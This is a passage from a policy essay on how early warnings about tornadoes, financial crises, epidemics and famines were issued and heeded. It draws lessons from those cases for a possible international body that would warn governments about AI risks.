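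Some people who seem to ignore a warning are unable to act on it. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia in 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had no safe place to shelter. So few interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest that when a government doesn't respond to a warning, the warning body should ask what the government was able to do before concluding that it ignored the warning.

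Tornado forecasters have become more reluctant to warn. Lim and colleagues report that the national false-alarm ratio has fallen since 2012, but so have the share of tornadoes that forecasters warn about and the notice they give. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons sees merit in reducing false alarms. But his study with Sutter found that false alarms and lead times affected casualties about equally, and concluded that trading one for the other would not save lives.

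An AI warning body would find it harder to earn trust than a weather service does, because it would issue so few warnings. The body in the example warns about once every seven years. Even if it worked as designed, there would be a 35 per cent chance that its first three warnings, issued over some 22 years, were all false. Its record would be too short to judge for many years, so governments would have to rely on its reasoning. How it explains its mistakes may therefore matter a great deal. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, but 35 per cent described a warning with no good grounds, a few of whom spoke of lies.

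### How common are costly false alarms?

Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged examples of governments regulating harmless things because of exaggerated fears, which critics of precaution often say happens. They drew the examples from the literature and interviews, and checked each against the scientific evidence. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed rules and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the feared risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. About a third were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

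The review refutes the claim that the critics' lists are full of proven mistakes, but it does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. The lists were not a representative sample of warnings, and some of the unsettled cases may yet prove harmless. The definition also leaves out alarms that did damage without leading to regulation, such as the one over a supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. British health authorities kept recommending the vaccine, but fewer parents had their children vaccinated.

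One of the four confirmed cases shows that a false alarm is not always a foolish decision. In January 1976, a new strain of swine flu, similar to the virus behind the 1918–19 pandemic, infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole US population at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths.

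The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. By those figures, vaccination was worth its price if the chance of a similar pandemic exceeded 2 to 3.5 per cent, provided that the vaccine prevented the entire loss and did no harm. Officials had good reason to think the chance was higher, because no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. They may have been wrong, though, to reject one government adviser's suggestion of making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others thought distributing it would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

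### The prevention paradox

When a response to a warning prevents the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm. People often call this the prevention paradox, though epidemiologists also use the term for a measure that greatly benefits a population while doing little for each person in it.

The body's record would look worse the better governments responded to its warnings. Suppose that governments heeded all 135 warnings in the earlier example and every response succeeded. The only harms would be the ten that the body had not warned about. An outsider who simply compared warnings with events would conclude that the body had been wrong every time, even though 40 of its warnings had each prevented a disaster.

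If a developer kept a dangerous model off the market after a warning from an AI warning body, critics could always claim that the model would have done no harm. Tornado forecasters largely avoid this problem because the tornado comes whether or not people take shelter.

Investigators could test that claim for some dangers. If hospitals repaired their software after a warning, testers could run the model against a copy of the old software on an isolated network. A successful break-in would show that the weakness had been real, but not that anyone would have exploited it. For biological weapons, no comparable test would be safe, but the body could still record, before anyone responds, what it expects to happen without a response and what evidence would prove it wrong.

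### Probabilities for harms without precedent

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, but harms that have never occurred have no past frequency from which to estimate one. One method, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of a first event next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without one. The result depends on when the count starts, which the mathematics doesn't determine. If the count starts with the release of GPT-4 in 2023, three years without an AI catastrophe give a 20 per cent chance of a first one next year. If it starts with the founding of AI research in 1956, seventy years without one give a 1.4 per cent chance.

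The disagreement would persist after a warning. If the body has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as before, someone who initially puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent would raise it to 67 per cent after a warning, while someone who starts at 1.4 per cent would raise it to 10 per cent. Both would have reasoned correctly. In practice they would probably also disagree about the hit rate, since nobody can measure it for a body that has never issued a warning.

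Even so, rough probabilities can settle some decisions. If every plausible estimate lies between 10 and 67 per cent, a measure that costs 5 per cent of the loss it would prevent is worth taking whichever estimate is right. The disagreement matters only for measures that are worth taking at some probabilities in that range but not at others, such as an order to withhold a valuable model.

The rule becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If a catastrophe would cost a thousand times as much as the response, the threshold for acting is a 0.1 per cent chance, which no expert can reliably distinguish from a 0.01 per cent chance. A sufficiently frightening scenario could then justify almost any measure. The measures also carry risks. If governments hold back a model because it can find software flaws, for example, they might prevent defenders from using it to repair those flaws.

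Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, in the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), suggest relying less on prediction. They describe a risk as uncertain when nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, or both, and they think this applies to many emerging AI risks. For example, advanced AI can clearly help with some cyberattacks, but it is unclear how much more frequent or damaging attacks will become as a result. They recommend that policymakers reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep the ability to change course.

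A hospital can keep offline backups and practise working without its network whether the chance of an attack is 2 per cent or 50. But governments cannot afford to protect against everything, and protection against a new pathogen costs far more than a set of backups, so they need some idea of which dangers are most likely. The main advantage of resilience is that it makes delay less dangerous, because a hospital that can run on paper for a week has time to find out whether a warning is true.

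## What became of warnings about financial crises?

Designers of AI warning bodies borrow from finance more than from any other field. Bremmer and Suleyman modelled their stability board on the Financial Stability Board, and Canada's AI minister has given his own plan a similar name. Finance also has an unusually full record of official warnings. Before the 2008 crisis, some official economists described the danger years ahead, while others with better access to finance ministers mostly reassured them. After the crisis, governments created new ways to warn, and some recipients in the European Union are now legally required to reply.

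### The warnings from Basel

In August 2003, two economists from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks that also does economic research for them, told a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that stable prices would not necessarily bring stable banks. Borio and White (2004), in *Whither monetary and financial stability*, argued that low inflation could let a credit boom run for longer. A central bank that looks only at inflation has no reason to raise interest rates while consumer prices are steady. Households and firms keep borrowing, and some of the money goes into houses and shares. The rising value of those assets makes further lending look safe, but borrowers still owe the debts when the assets lose value.

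Borio and White also pointed out that Japan, the Nordic countries and several East Asian economies had grown fast and rather steadily before their banking crises, so a long period of steady growth was no evidence of safety.

Borio and White's argument describes much of what followed, but it fell short of an early warning. They did not predict a particular crisis, and they presented the argument as an interpretation that deserved further study. Acting on it could also have meant raising interest rates, and losing some jobs, when inflation was low.

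A blunter warning came too late to be much use. The BIS's *77th Annual Report 2006/07* (2007), published on 24 June 2007, opened by describing the world economy's strong performance. But the bank also warned that easy credit had left the world more exposed to a 1930s-style slump than most people understood, according to a *Telegraph* article reposted in Naked Capitalism's *BIS warns of Great Depression dangers from credit spree* (2007). The blogger expected newspapers to report the story, but not very prominently. By August, banks were struggling to borrow from one another. Fund managers had time to sell risky securities after the warning, but parliaments could not rewrite mortgage rules in less than two months.

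In 2008 Third World Network, a campaign and research group, noted that the Bank for International Settlements had warned repeatedly about credit and low interest rates for a decade. Anyone who predicts trouble every year will eventually be right, so this record doesn't prove foresight, though the bank's defenders can cite it as proof. A minister who had heard the warning through several good years had some reason to discount it.

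### Why the IMF did not sound the alarm

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was better placed to reach governments. Its staff regularly examine member countries' economies, and twice a year they publish a *World Economic Outlook* and a *Global Financial Stability Report*. After the crisis, the fund's Independent Evaluation Office compared what the staff had written with what had happened. Its report, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues, 2011), concluded that from 2004 to mid-2007 the IMF did not warn its members of the weaknesses that caused the crisis.

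The evaluators asked whether IMF staff had noticed the growing weaknesses and told anyone about them. They did not expect staff to have predicted the date or size of the crisis. Staff had noticed several weaknesses, and in the stability report they described complacent investors, complex instruments bought with borrowed money, and the movement of risk from banks to other firms. But they did not estimate how much damage these could do, and in the April 2007 edition of the better-known *Outlook*, the IMF forecast continued strong growth and judged that global risks had declined. Officials came away thinking that the IMF was worried only about inflation and the large deficits and surpluses between countries.

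The IMF's own chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, had given a more specific warning in August 2005, also at Jackson Hole. He explained how a loss of confidence could stop banks from lending to one another and cause a liquidity crisis, in which institutions cannot find cash. He thought this unlikely but so costly that governments should prepare for it, much as the cost-loss rule advises. The IMF put the speech on its website, but its staff did not follow up his analysis. Most of them also thought such a crisis unlikely, and apparently took that as a reason not to pursue it.

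Iceland is perhaps the most embarrassing case. Its banking sector had grown from about 100 per cent of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000 per cent, yet in 2007 IMF staff called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". In August 2008, shortly before the largest banks collapsed, the IMF issued two reports on Iceland. Staff described the banking system as resilient in one and gave a rather alarming assessment in the other, so an Icelandic minister who already held either view could have found support for it.

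The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed the fund's failure to warn of the financial crisis on groupthink, deference and poor communication between departments. Most staff believed that sophisticated financial markets could largely regulate themselves. They hesitated to contradict American and British officials, who had more banking data and many highly qualified economists. In one survey, almost half of the respondents in the departments that deal with individual countries said they seldom or never used the fund's own stability report. The office did not consider lack of data a core reason for the failure. Staff had ignored or misread available figures on credit growth and household debt, and they had raised the alarm about some emerging economies with poorer data.

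Several senior IMF staff thought that strong dissent could "ruin one's career". Officials in some large advanced economies openly pressed staff to soften criticism, although staff reported no such pressure from the United States. The evaluators concluded that politics was not a major cause, with the possible exception of self-censorship. This suggests that access to developers' records may not be enough for an AI warning body, because its staff could still fail if they relied on the developers to interpret them.

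In 2001 the IMF launched a systematic search for countries at risk, called the "Vulnerability Exercise", but it covered only emerging economies. Using data from September 2007, staff rated every emerging economy that later sought an IMF programme as having medium or high vulnerability. That result is impressive, but less so if many countries that escaped the crisis received the same rating. Some board members and senior staff had suggested including advanced economies as early as 2003–04. Others later told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to inform those governments.

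In 2009 the IMF created a version for advanced economies and ran it on data available in 2006. The United States, Britain and Iceland all came out as at high risk of a crisis in 2007. The test was partly circular, because its designers already knew which countries had got into trouble. Still, it suggests that the fund could have assessed the risk to advanced economies in time.

Governments might not have welcomed a stronger warning. In April 2008 the IMF estimated that financial-sector losses could reach $1 trillion, and senior officials in some advanced economies called the figure alarmist. By that summer the fund's leaders were again saying in public that the worst was over, and in September the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

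Officials from member countries told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that the fund had done no worse than others in foreseeing the crisis. That is a fair defence of the fund's economists but a weak defence of the fund itself, which exists partly to identify what others miss. Christine Lagarde, who became head of the IMF in 2011, called the failure "a humbling fact", according to vLex's *IMF Rethinks Approach to Assessing Risks, Global Linkages*.

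### Confidential warnings to ministers

In April 2009 the G20 turned an existing forum of finance officials into the Financial Stability Board. The board and the IMF now run a joint Early Warning Exercise. Twice a year, they privately present finance ministers and central-bank governors with a few unlikely but highly damaging scenarios and possible responses. The exercise gives warnings like Rajan's a regular place on ministers' agenda.

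Secrecy has a particular justification in finance because a public warning can cause the harm it describes. If officials announced that a bank might fail, its customers would withdraw their money and the bank probably would fail. Staff may also speak more frankly in private. But secrecy prevents outsiders from counting the exercise's correct warnings and false alarms, and voters cannot punish a minister for ignoring a warning they never heard about.

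Secrecy doesn't guarantee frankness either. Lamdany and colleagues found that the IMF's confidential briefings to its board before the crisis largely matched its public message. In July 2007, staff were still telling the board privately that global growth would remain strong.

The evaluators wanted the IMF to err more often on the side of emphasising risks, which means accepting more false alarms. They acknowledged that member governments would have to agree. They noted that the IMF had promised similar reforms after earlier crises but had not carried out all of them.

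### Act or explain in the European Union

EU lawmakers went further and required some recipients of warnings to answer. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The president of the European Central Bank chairs it, and the heads of national central banks have most of its votes. Members may not work in the financial industry or, since a 2019 amendment, hold a post in a member state's central government.

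The ESRB can issue a warning, which identifies a significant risk, or a recommendation, which also proposes a remedy and sets a timetable. Recommendations are subject to an act-or-explain rule. A government or regulator that receives one must tell the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council of member states' ministers and the European Commission what it has done, and must "substantiate any inaction". Recipients of a warning have no such duty, but the ESRB must monitor what happens after both warnings and recommendations.

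If the ESRB finds an explanation inadequate, it informs the recipient, the Parliament and the Council in confidence. Where the recommendation was public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's president to present the finding, and the recipient can ask to join the discussion. The regulation provides for no fine, so a government willing to accept the embarrassment can continue as before.

The voting rules make a recommendation, the stronger instrument, harder to adopt than a warning. A warning needs a simple majority of the voting members present, while a recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast, as does a decision to publish either. The ESRB must also notify the Council before publication, early enough for ministers to react. Members must act in the interest of the whole EU, but the regulation does not stop a central-bank governor from voting on a recommendation that her own institution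 would have to carry out. She may be reluctant to approve it, but if she did, she would find it hard to claim later that she had not understood it.

### The housing warnings

In November 2016 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published housing-market warnings to eight countries: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The warnings concerned high household debt and rising or overvalued house prices. In September 2019 the ESRB published recommendations to all but Austria and the United Kingdom, having judged that the other six had not done enough. That month it also sent first warnings to Czechia, France, Germany, Iceland and Norway.

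The responses varied widely, and they do not line up neatly with the legal duty:

| Country | What the ESRB sent | What the country did |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Warning 2016, recommendation 2019 | Passed a law in December 2019 that allowed limits on mortgages; limits applied from January 2021 |
| Netherlands | Warning 2016, recommendation 2019 | Kept allowing loans of up to 100 per cent of a home's value; required banks to hold more capital against mortgages from 2022 |
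| France | Warning 2019 | Issued guidelines on repayments and loan length in December 2019; made them binding in January 2022 |
| Germany | Warning 2019, recommendation 2022 | Announced higher capital requirements for banks in January 2022 |
| Austria | Warning 2016, recommendation 2022 | Introduced binding limits on mortgages in August 2022; let them expire in mid-2025 |

France was not required to act or explain, but it acted within three months of the published warning. The Netherlands was required to do one or the other. It chose to explain rather than lower its limit on the size of loans, because a lower limit would have made it harder for first-time buyers to get a home. Austria is better evidence for the act-or-explain rule. It relied on voluntary standards for years after its warning but adopted binding limits within six months after its recommendation was published.

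Even there, nobody can be sure that the recommendation was decisive. House prices were still rising, and Austrian officials had concerns of their own. In most countries, the central bankers who discussed the risks at the ESRB also worked on them at home.

It is still unclear whether the warnings were right. When interest rates rose in 2022, house prices fell in several countries, including Germany, Sweden and Luxembourg, but no banking crisis followed. The new limits may have helped, or the danger may have been smaller than the ESRB thought.

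The ESRB also grades how well recipients follow its recommendations. It decided to publish the grades to put more force behind its advice, according to MLex's *European Systemic Risk Board*. In one assessment, summarised by the legal news service JD Supra, every authority was fully or largely compliant with a recommendation on how to set the countercyclical buffer, a capital requirement for banks. Such a grade is good evidence that officials followed the agreed procedure, but much weaker evidence that the banks ended up with enough capital.

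### An indicator tied to a response

The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom and can use to absorb losses afterwards. It is one of the few tools for which regulators from many countries have agreed in advance how strongly to respond to an indicator.

That indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, which grew out of work by Borio and his colleague Philip Lowe at the BIS. Statisticians add up all credit to households and non-financial firms, divide it by GDP and compare the ratio with its long-run trend. The gap is the difference, in percentage points. In 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published a guide for turning the gap into a capital requirement. Below a gap of 2 points, the guide suggests no buffer. At 10 points or more, it suggests the maximum of 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted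 assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. For a gap *g* between those levels, the buffer in per cent is

2.5 × (*g* − 2) / 8

Suppose a country has a GDP of €500 billion and €780 billion of credit, so its credit-to-GDP ratio is 156 per cent. If the trend is 150 per cent, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25 per cent. A bank with risk-weighted assets of €40 billion would need another €500 million of capital. Regulators normally announce an increase up to a year ahead, so that banks have time to raise the money, but they can lower the buffer at once.

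Now suppose a recession cuts GDP by 4 per cent, to €480 billion, while credit stays the same. The ratio rises to 162.5 per cent. If the trend has risen to 151, the gap is 11.5 points and the formula gives the maximum buffer. The bank would need a further €500 million just when its customers were losing their jobs.

This example illustrates an objection by the economists Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina, who showed in 2011 that the gap often moves in the opposite direction to economic growth. A regulator who followed the formula mechanically might therefore tighten requirements in bad times and relax them in good ones. The rule's defenders reply that the buffer is meant to protect banks from the results of a credit boom, which can continue through a slow year, and that regulators should release it when a crisis comes, regardless of the formula.

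The trend is also hard to estimate at the end of a data series, which is where regulators need it. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found in 2011 that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself, mostly because new data changed the estimated trend. BIS economists answered that a warning indicator only has to rise before crises, even if it doesn't match later estimates. In tests on many countries, the gap calculated with the data of the time was among the best single indicators. However, a long boom pulls the trend upwards, so the gap can stay negative for years after a crash and miss the start of the next boom.

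The Basel Committee therefore treats the formula as a guide that regulators should combine with judgement. Some regulators have also reduced their dependence on it by requiring a buffer in ordinary times. The Bank of England, for example, aims for 2 per cent when risks are neither high nor low. Credit gaps had not predicted the pandemic, but when it struck in March 2020, regulators that had already built up a buffer could release it immediately, an option that those with a buffer of zero did not have.

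The formula saves time in a boom. Regulators can still argue about whether a gap of 6 points is misleading, but they do not first have to negotiate what response it should trigger. A similar approach could suit any danger whose indicators are poor but whose precautions are cheap.

### Do stability reports make banks safer?

Most central banks now publish regular reports on financial stability. In *Financial Stability Reports*, Čihák, Muñoz and colleagues (2012) found that publishing a report was by itself only weakly linked to stability, but countries with better reports tended to have more stable financial systems. They also found that many reports were still backward-looking and neglected the connections between institutions.

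The correlation doesn't show that clear writing prevents crises, because a country with capable officials is likely to have both good reports and good supervision. Still, the weak result for publication is a reason to doubt that an annual AI report would change much merely by being published.

*Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports* (Correa, Garud and colleagues, 2017) studied the tone of reports from 30 countries between 2005 and 2015. It used a dictionary of words that are positive or negative in this context, since a general dictionary would misread many financial terms. Each report's score was the number of negative words minus the number of positive words, divided by the total number of words. A more negative tone helped to predict banking crises.

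Central banks did know something about the coming crises, and their choice of words showed it. This gives some support to the idea that official reports contain early signals, though the sample includes few separate crises because so many of the bank failures happened around 2008. It does not mean that anyone acted on the reports. If governments had prevented a crisis after every gloomy report, a gloomy tone would not have predicted crises.

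### How far the comparison with AI holds

Financial regulators could test the credit gap on decades of data from dozens of countries, including many banking crises. The levels of 2 and 10 points come from that history. For frontier AI, METR's time horizons go back only to models from 2019, the tests change as models saturate them, and no catastrophe has occurred that could be used to calibrate a danger level. The IMF's economists made a serious mistake even with a long financial history to study, so people who study AI, with much less history, should expect to make mistakes too.

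Before warnings about financial crises improved, supervisors could already inspect a bank's books and order it to hold more capital, and central banks could lend it money within hours. The ESRB's recommendations go to authorities that can generally do what it asks, or at least request a law from their parliament. An AI warning would often go to a government with no authority over the developer, so under an act-or-explain rule that government would usually just explain why it had not acted.

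Another difference is that financial supervisors can respond in smaller steps. A supervisor who is slightly worried can ask banks for slightly more capital, and if she is wrong, they lose some profit. A government worried about an AI model can sometimes limit access to only trusted users, but it may have to choose between allowing the release and stopping it. Stopping a release takes far more certainty than raising a capital buffer by half a percentage point.

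Warning about AI should be easier than warning about financial crises in two respects. Only a few developers build frontier models, whereas the 2008 crisis spread through thousands of banks, funds and insurers in many countries. A public warning about AI is also less likely than one about banks to cause the harm it describes, unless attackers can learn from it how to cause that harm. The case for warning ministers only in private is therefore weaker for AI.

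## What became of warnings about epidemics and famines?

Health officials and famine analysts can issue formal warnings under published criteria, which financial regulators could not do before 2008. The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency, and food-security analysts can classify a district as in famine. In two of the worst cases, COVID-19 and the Somali famine of 2011, governments lost more time after the warnings than before them.

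### The WHO's emergency declaration

The *International Health Regulations*, which bind 196 states, provide for a warning called a public health emergency of international concern. An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response.

Health officials in the country with the outbreak first ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether the disease could well spread abroad and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO's director-general can then convene an emergency committee of outside experts, who also hear from the affected government. The committee advises the director-general, who makes the final decision.

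A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers. They lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them, and no government has to follow them. The regulations require governments to explain themselves only when they do more than the WHO advises. A government that closes its border must give the WHO its health reasons within 48 hours, but one that does nothing has no such duty. This is nearly the reverse of the EU's act-or-explain rule for financial risks. States wanted to protect trade and travel, with good reason, since a country that expects ruinous border closures may hide an outbreak.

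### Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

The WHO first declared such an emergency on 25 April 2009, after a new swine-flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. Unlike the virus at Fort Dix in 1976, this one spread around the world. In June the WHO also moved to phase 6, the top level of a separate pandemic scale that measured how far a virus had spread, not how many people it killed. Several European governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at phase 6, so they had to buy vaccine whether or not the disease was severe. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people.

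Most patients had only a mild illness. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of spreading unjustified fear and causing governments to waste public money. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, revealed that some experts who helped write the WHO's pandemic guidelines had taken money from makers of flu drugs and vaccines. The WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee secret, so nobody outside could check the members for similar ties. An independent review found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy.

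The alarm had some basis, though. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed around 280,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. The WHO was right to declare an emergency under its criteria, but governments made the mistake of tying an expensive response to an indicator that ignored severity.

The WHO responded too slowly to Ebola in 2014. Guinea reported an outbreak in March, and within days Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating patients there, said the outbreak's geographical spread was unprecedented. A WHO spokesman publicly disagreed. The WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, by which time more than 900 people had died. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, WHO officials had worried in June that a declaration would anger the affected governments and hurt their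 economies. They had some reason to worry, since dozens of countries restricted travel from West Africa after the declaration, against the WHO's advice.

The epidemic killed more than 11,300 people. Some observers think the criticism over swine flu had made the WHO timid. This is plausible but hard to prove, because officials also had diplomatic reasons to wait. A panel that the WHO commissioned called the delay unjustifiable. It proposed an intermediate alert, which would let the WHO warn governments before an outbreak met the criteria for a full emergency.

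### COVID-19 and the lost month

The WHO still had no intermediate alert when its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss a new coronavirus in China. Members could only advise for or against declaring an emergency, and they could not agree. They met again a week later, and on 30 January Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency. By then China had reported more than 7,000 cases, but the rest of the world had confirmed fewer than 100 and no deaths. The WHO acted far earlier in this outbreak than it had with Ebola.

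The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed the response between September 2020 and May 2021 at the request of the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states set its policy. The panel blamed the WHO's formal procedures for part of the delay and thought the declaration should have come on 22 January, as Common Dreams (2021) reported. It also criticised governments for what they did next, calling February 2020 "a lost month" in which countries could still have taken steps to curtail the epidemic, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. Many governments took drastic action only around 11 March, when Tedros first called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the regulations.

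The Panel estimated that the WHO's declaration came eight days late, and another 41 days passed between the declaration and 11 March. If cases doubled every five days, an illustrative figure, they would triple in eight days and multiply nearly 300-fold in 41. A faster response to the declaration could therefore have helped much more than an earlier declaration would have.

The Panel was judging in hindsight. In February nobody knew how many infected people had no symptoms, and ministers would have struggled to justify closing schools over a handful of cases. But governments could have bought protective equipment and expanded testing at little cost compared with the possible loss. The Panel praised China and several other countries in Asia and the Pacific for acting early, so the available information was enough for some governments to act on.

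The declaration may also have been too imprecise. It was the WHO's sixth in eleven years, and the 2014 declaration for polio was still in force. Governments could not tell from the label alone whether the new emergency resembled polio, which had required little of most of them, or the flu of 1918.

### A general warning and a new level of alarm

Governments had received a more general warning only months earlier. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of political leaders and health experts convened by the WHO and the World Bank after the Ebola epidemic, published *A World at Risk*. The board warned that a fast-moving respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy, and it asked heads of government to invest in preparedness. A year later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the board complained that leaders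 had known about the danger and done too little.

*A World at Risk* was closer to an assessment than to an early warning, because it pointed to no sign that a pandemic had become more likely that autumn. A government also could not have rebuilt its stockpiles in the three months left before the outbreak. The report is therefore weak evidence that governments ignore warnings. The longer record is stronger evidence, because the independent review of the swine-flu response had already concluded in 2011 that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

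After COVID-19, member states spent two years renegotiating the health regulations and approved amendments on 1 June 2024, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The amendments create a "pandemic emergency", which Health Policy Watch describes as the highest level of alarm. The amended text, published by the Council of the EU, defines it as an international health emergency caused by a communicable disease. The disease must be, or be at high risk of, spreading widely across several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

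The new level gives ministers a clearer signal than the old label, and because its definition includes the words "high risk", the director-general can use it before hospitals are full. But governments can still ignore the WHO's recommendations. A new committee of member states will help countries carry out the regulations, but it cannot punish them. States added the new level for severe outbreaks but rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below a full emergency, much like the intermediate alert proposed after Ebola. That alert would have covered the uncertain early stage of an outbreak, when a response would cost least. The United States rejected all of the amendments in July 2025.

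### When does a food crisis become a famine?

Famines develop more slowly than epidemics, usually over many months, so analysts have more time to see them coming. UN agencies, charities and governments share a scale for them, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). Its five phases are minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. An area is in famine when

- at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food,
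- at least 30 per cent of children under five suffer from acute malnutrition, and
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

The last condition means 20 deaths a day, or about 600 a month, in a district of 100,000 people. A population of that size in sub-Saharan Africa averaged about four deaths a day in 2010.

A shared numerical scale makes it harder for officials to argue over what to call a food crisis while people starve. But these thresholds are based on deaths and malnutrition that have already occurred, so a famine classification comes too late to be an early warning. To warn early, analysts must project which phase an area will reach in the coming months. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government founded in 1985 after famines in Ethiopia and Sudan, makes such projections from rainfall,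 harvests, food prices and nutrition surveys.

### Somalia in 2011

The analysts did their job well in Somalia. In *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, Bailey (2012) found that FEWS NET and its UN counterpart for Somalia issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings in the eleven months before the famine. Their warnings became more specific over time. The analysts first said that poor spring rains would bring an extreme crisis, then that famine was possible if the rains failed, and finally that the worst case was happening.

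Donors were slow to give to the UN's appeal for Somalia until the UN declared a famine in two of the country's regions on 20 July 2011. They had given $309 million in the seven months before the declaration, and they gave another $316 million in the month after it.

Many people died because of the delay. *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) gives a best estimate of 258,000 more deaths between October 2010 and April 2012 than there would have been without the emergency, with a range of 244,000 to 273,000. About 133,000 of the dead were children under five. The researchers combined about 200 household surveys with a statistical model that used food prices, wages, armed conflict, epidemics and aid to fill gaps in the survey data. Other assumptions about normal mortality, which they trusted less, gave totals as low as 143,000.

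Deaths rose above the normal level in October 2010, nine months before the famine declaration, and exceeded it by more than 20,000 a month from May to October 2011. Donors who waited for the declaration were therefore waiting for evidence that tens of thousands of people had died.

### Why the money came late

Bailey interviewed 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and early-warning systems, and held a two-day workshop with experts. He found that officials had good personal reasons to wait. An official who released money for a crisis that never came would have wasted taxpayers' money in a way that was easy to trace, and could damage her career. If she waited for certainty and people died, nobody was likely to hold her responsible. She also couldn't expect much credit for preventing a famine, since it is hard to prove that one would otherwise have happened.

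Aid agencies had similar problems. Field staff watched the forecasts, but managers at distant headquarters decided whether to respond, and often it was unclear which manager was responsible. Some employees forwarded a warning by email and considered their duty done. In one agency, staff hesitated to raise the alarm because they wrongly thought an emergency response would put them over budget.

*Managing Famine Risk* (Bailey 2013), the larger study that followed, identifies donors' politics as the most important single cause of delay. Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, controlled much of southern Somalia. Under American law, aid workers faced up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached the group, and aid to Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011. The World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, had left the area in January 2010 after attacks on its staff, and al-Shabaab then banned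 it from returning. Western governments knew that people were going hungry, but they were more worried that aid would feed al-Shabaab.

Some analysts whom Bailey cites think earlier money might not have prevented the famine, because so few agencies could reach the hungry. This is a serious objection to blaming the famine on ignored warnings alone. But donors' own anti-terrorism rules were part of the reason agencies could not work there, and governments could have relaxed those rules when the first warnings came. Donors were also quick to help when it served their interests. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ethiopia became an important American ally, and donors responded much faster to its food crisis of 2003 than they had to the one in 2000.

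Some herders in Kenya could not have used a drought warning. When an aid worker asked what they would do differently if they knew a drought was coming, they told her they would change nothing. Traditionally they would have moved their animals or sold some early, but restrictions on movement and trade had made both difficult.

### The better response of 2017

The memory of the 2011 famine changed behaviour when the rains failed again in late 2016. The Somali government, aid agencies and donors responded to the early signs and coordinated their appeals, according to *The 2017 pre-famine response in Somalia* (Clayton, Ibrahim and Yusuf, 2019). Donors had delivered $667 million by September 2017 (Watkins, 2017, *How to Free Children Like Samira from Somalia's Cycle of Drought*), and no famine occurred. Even so, the people Clayton and colleagues interviewed thought the response had come late and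 that agencies should have adapted their programmes on a large scale in 2016.

A review for DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, considered it reasonable to give the fast response part of the credit for preventing a famine, along with money sent home by Somalis abroad and communities' own efforts. But it acknowledged that a famine might not have happened even without the response. Circumstances had also improved since 2011, as Al-Shabaab controlled fewer towns and agencies could reach many people by sending cash to their phones.

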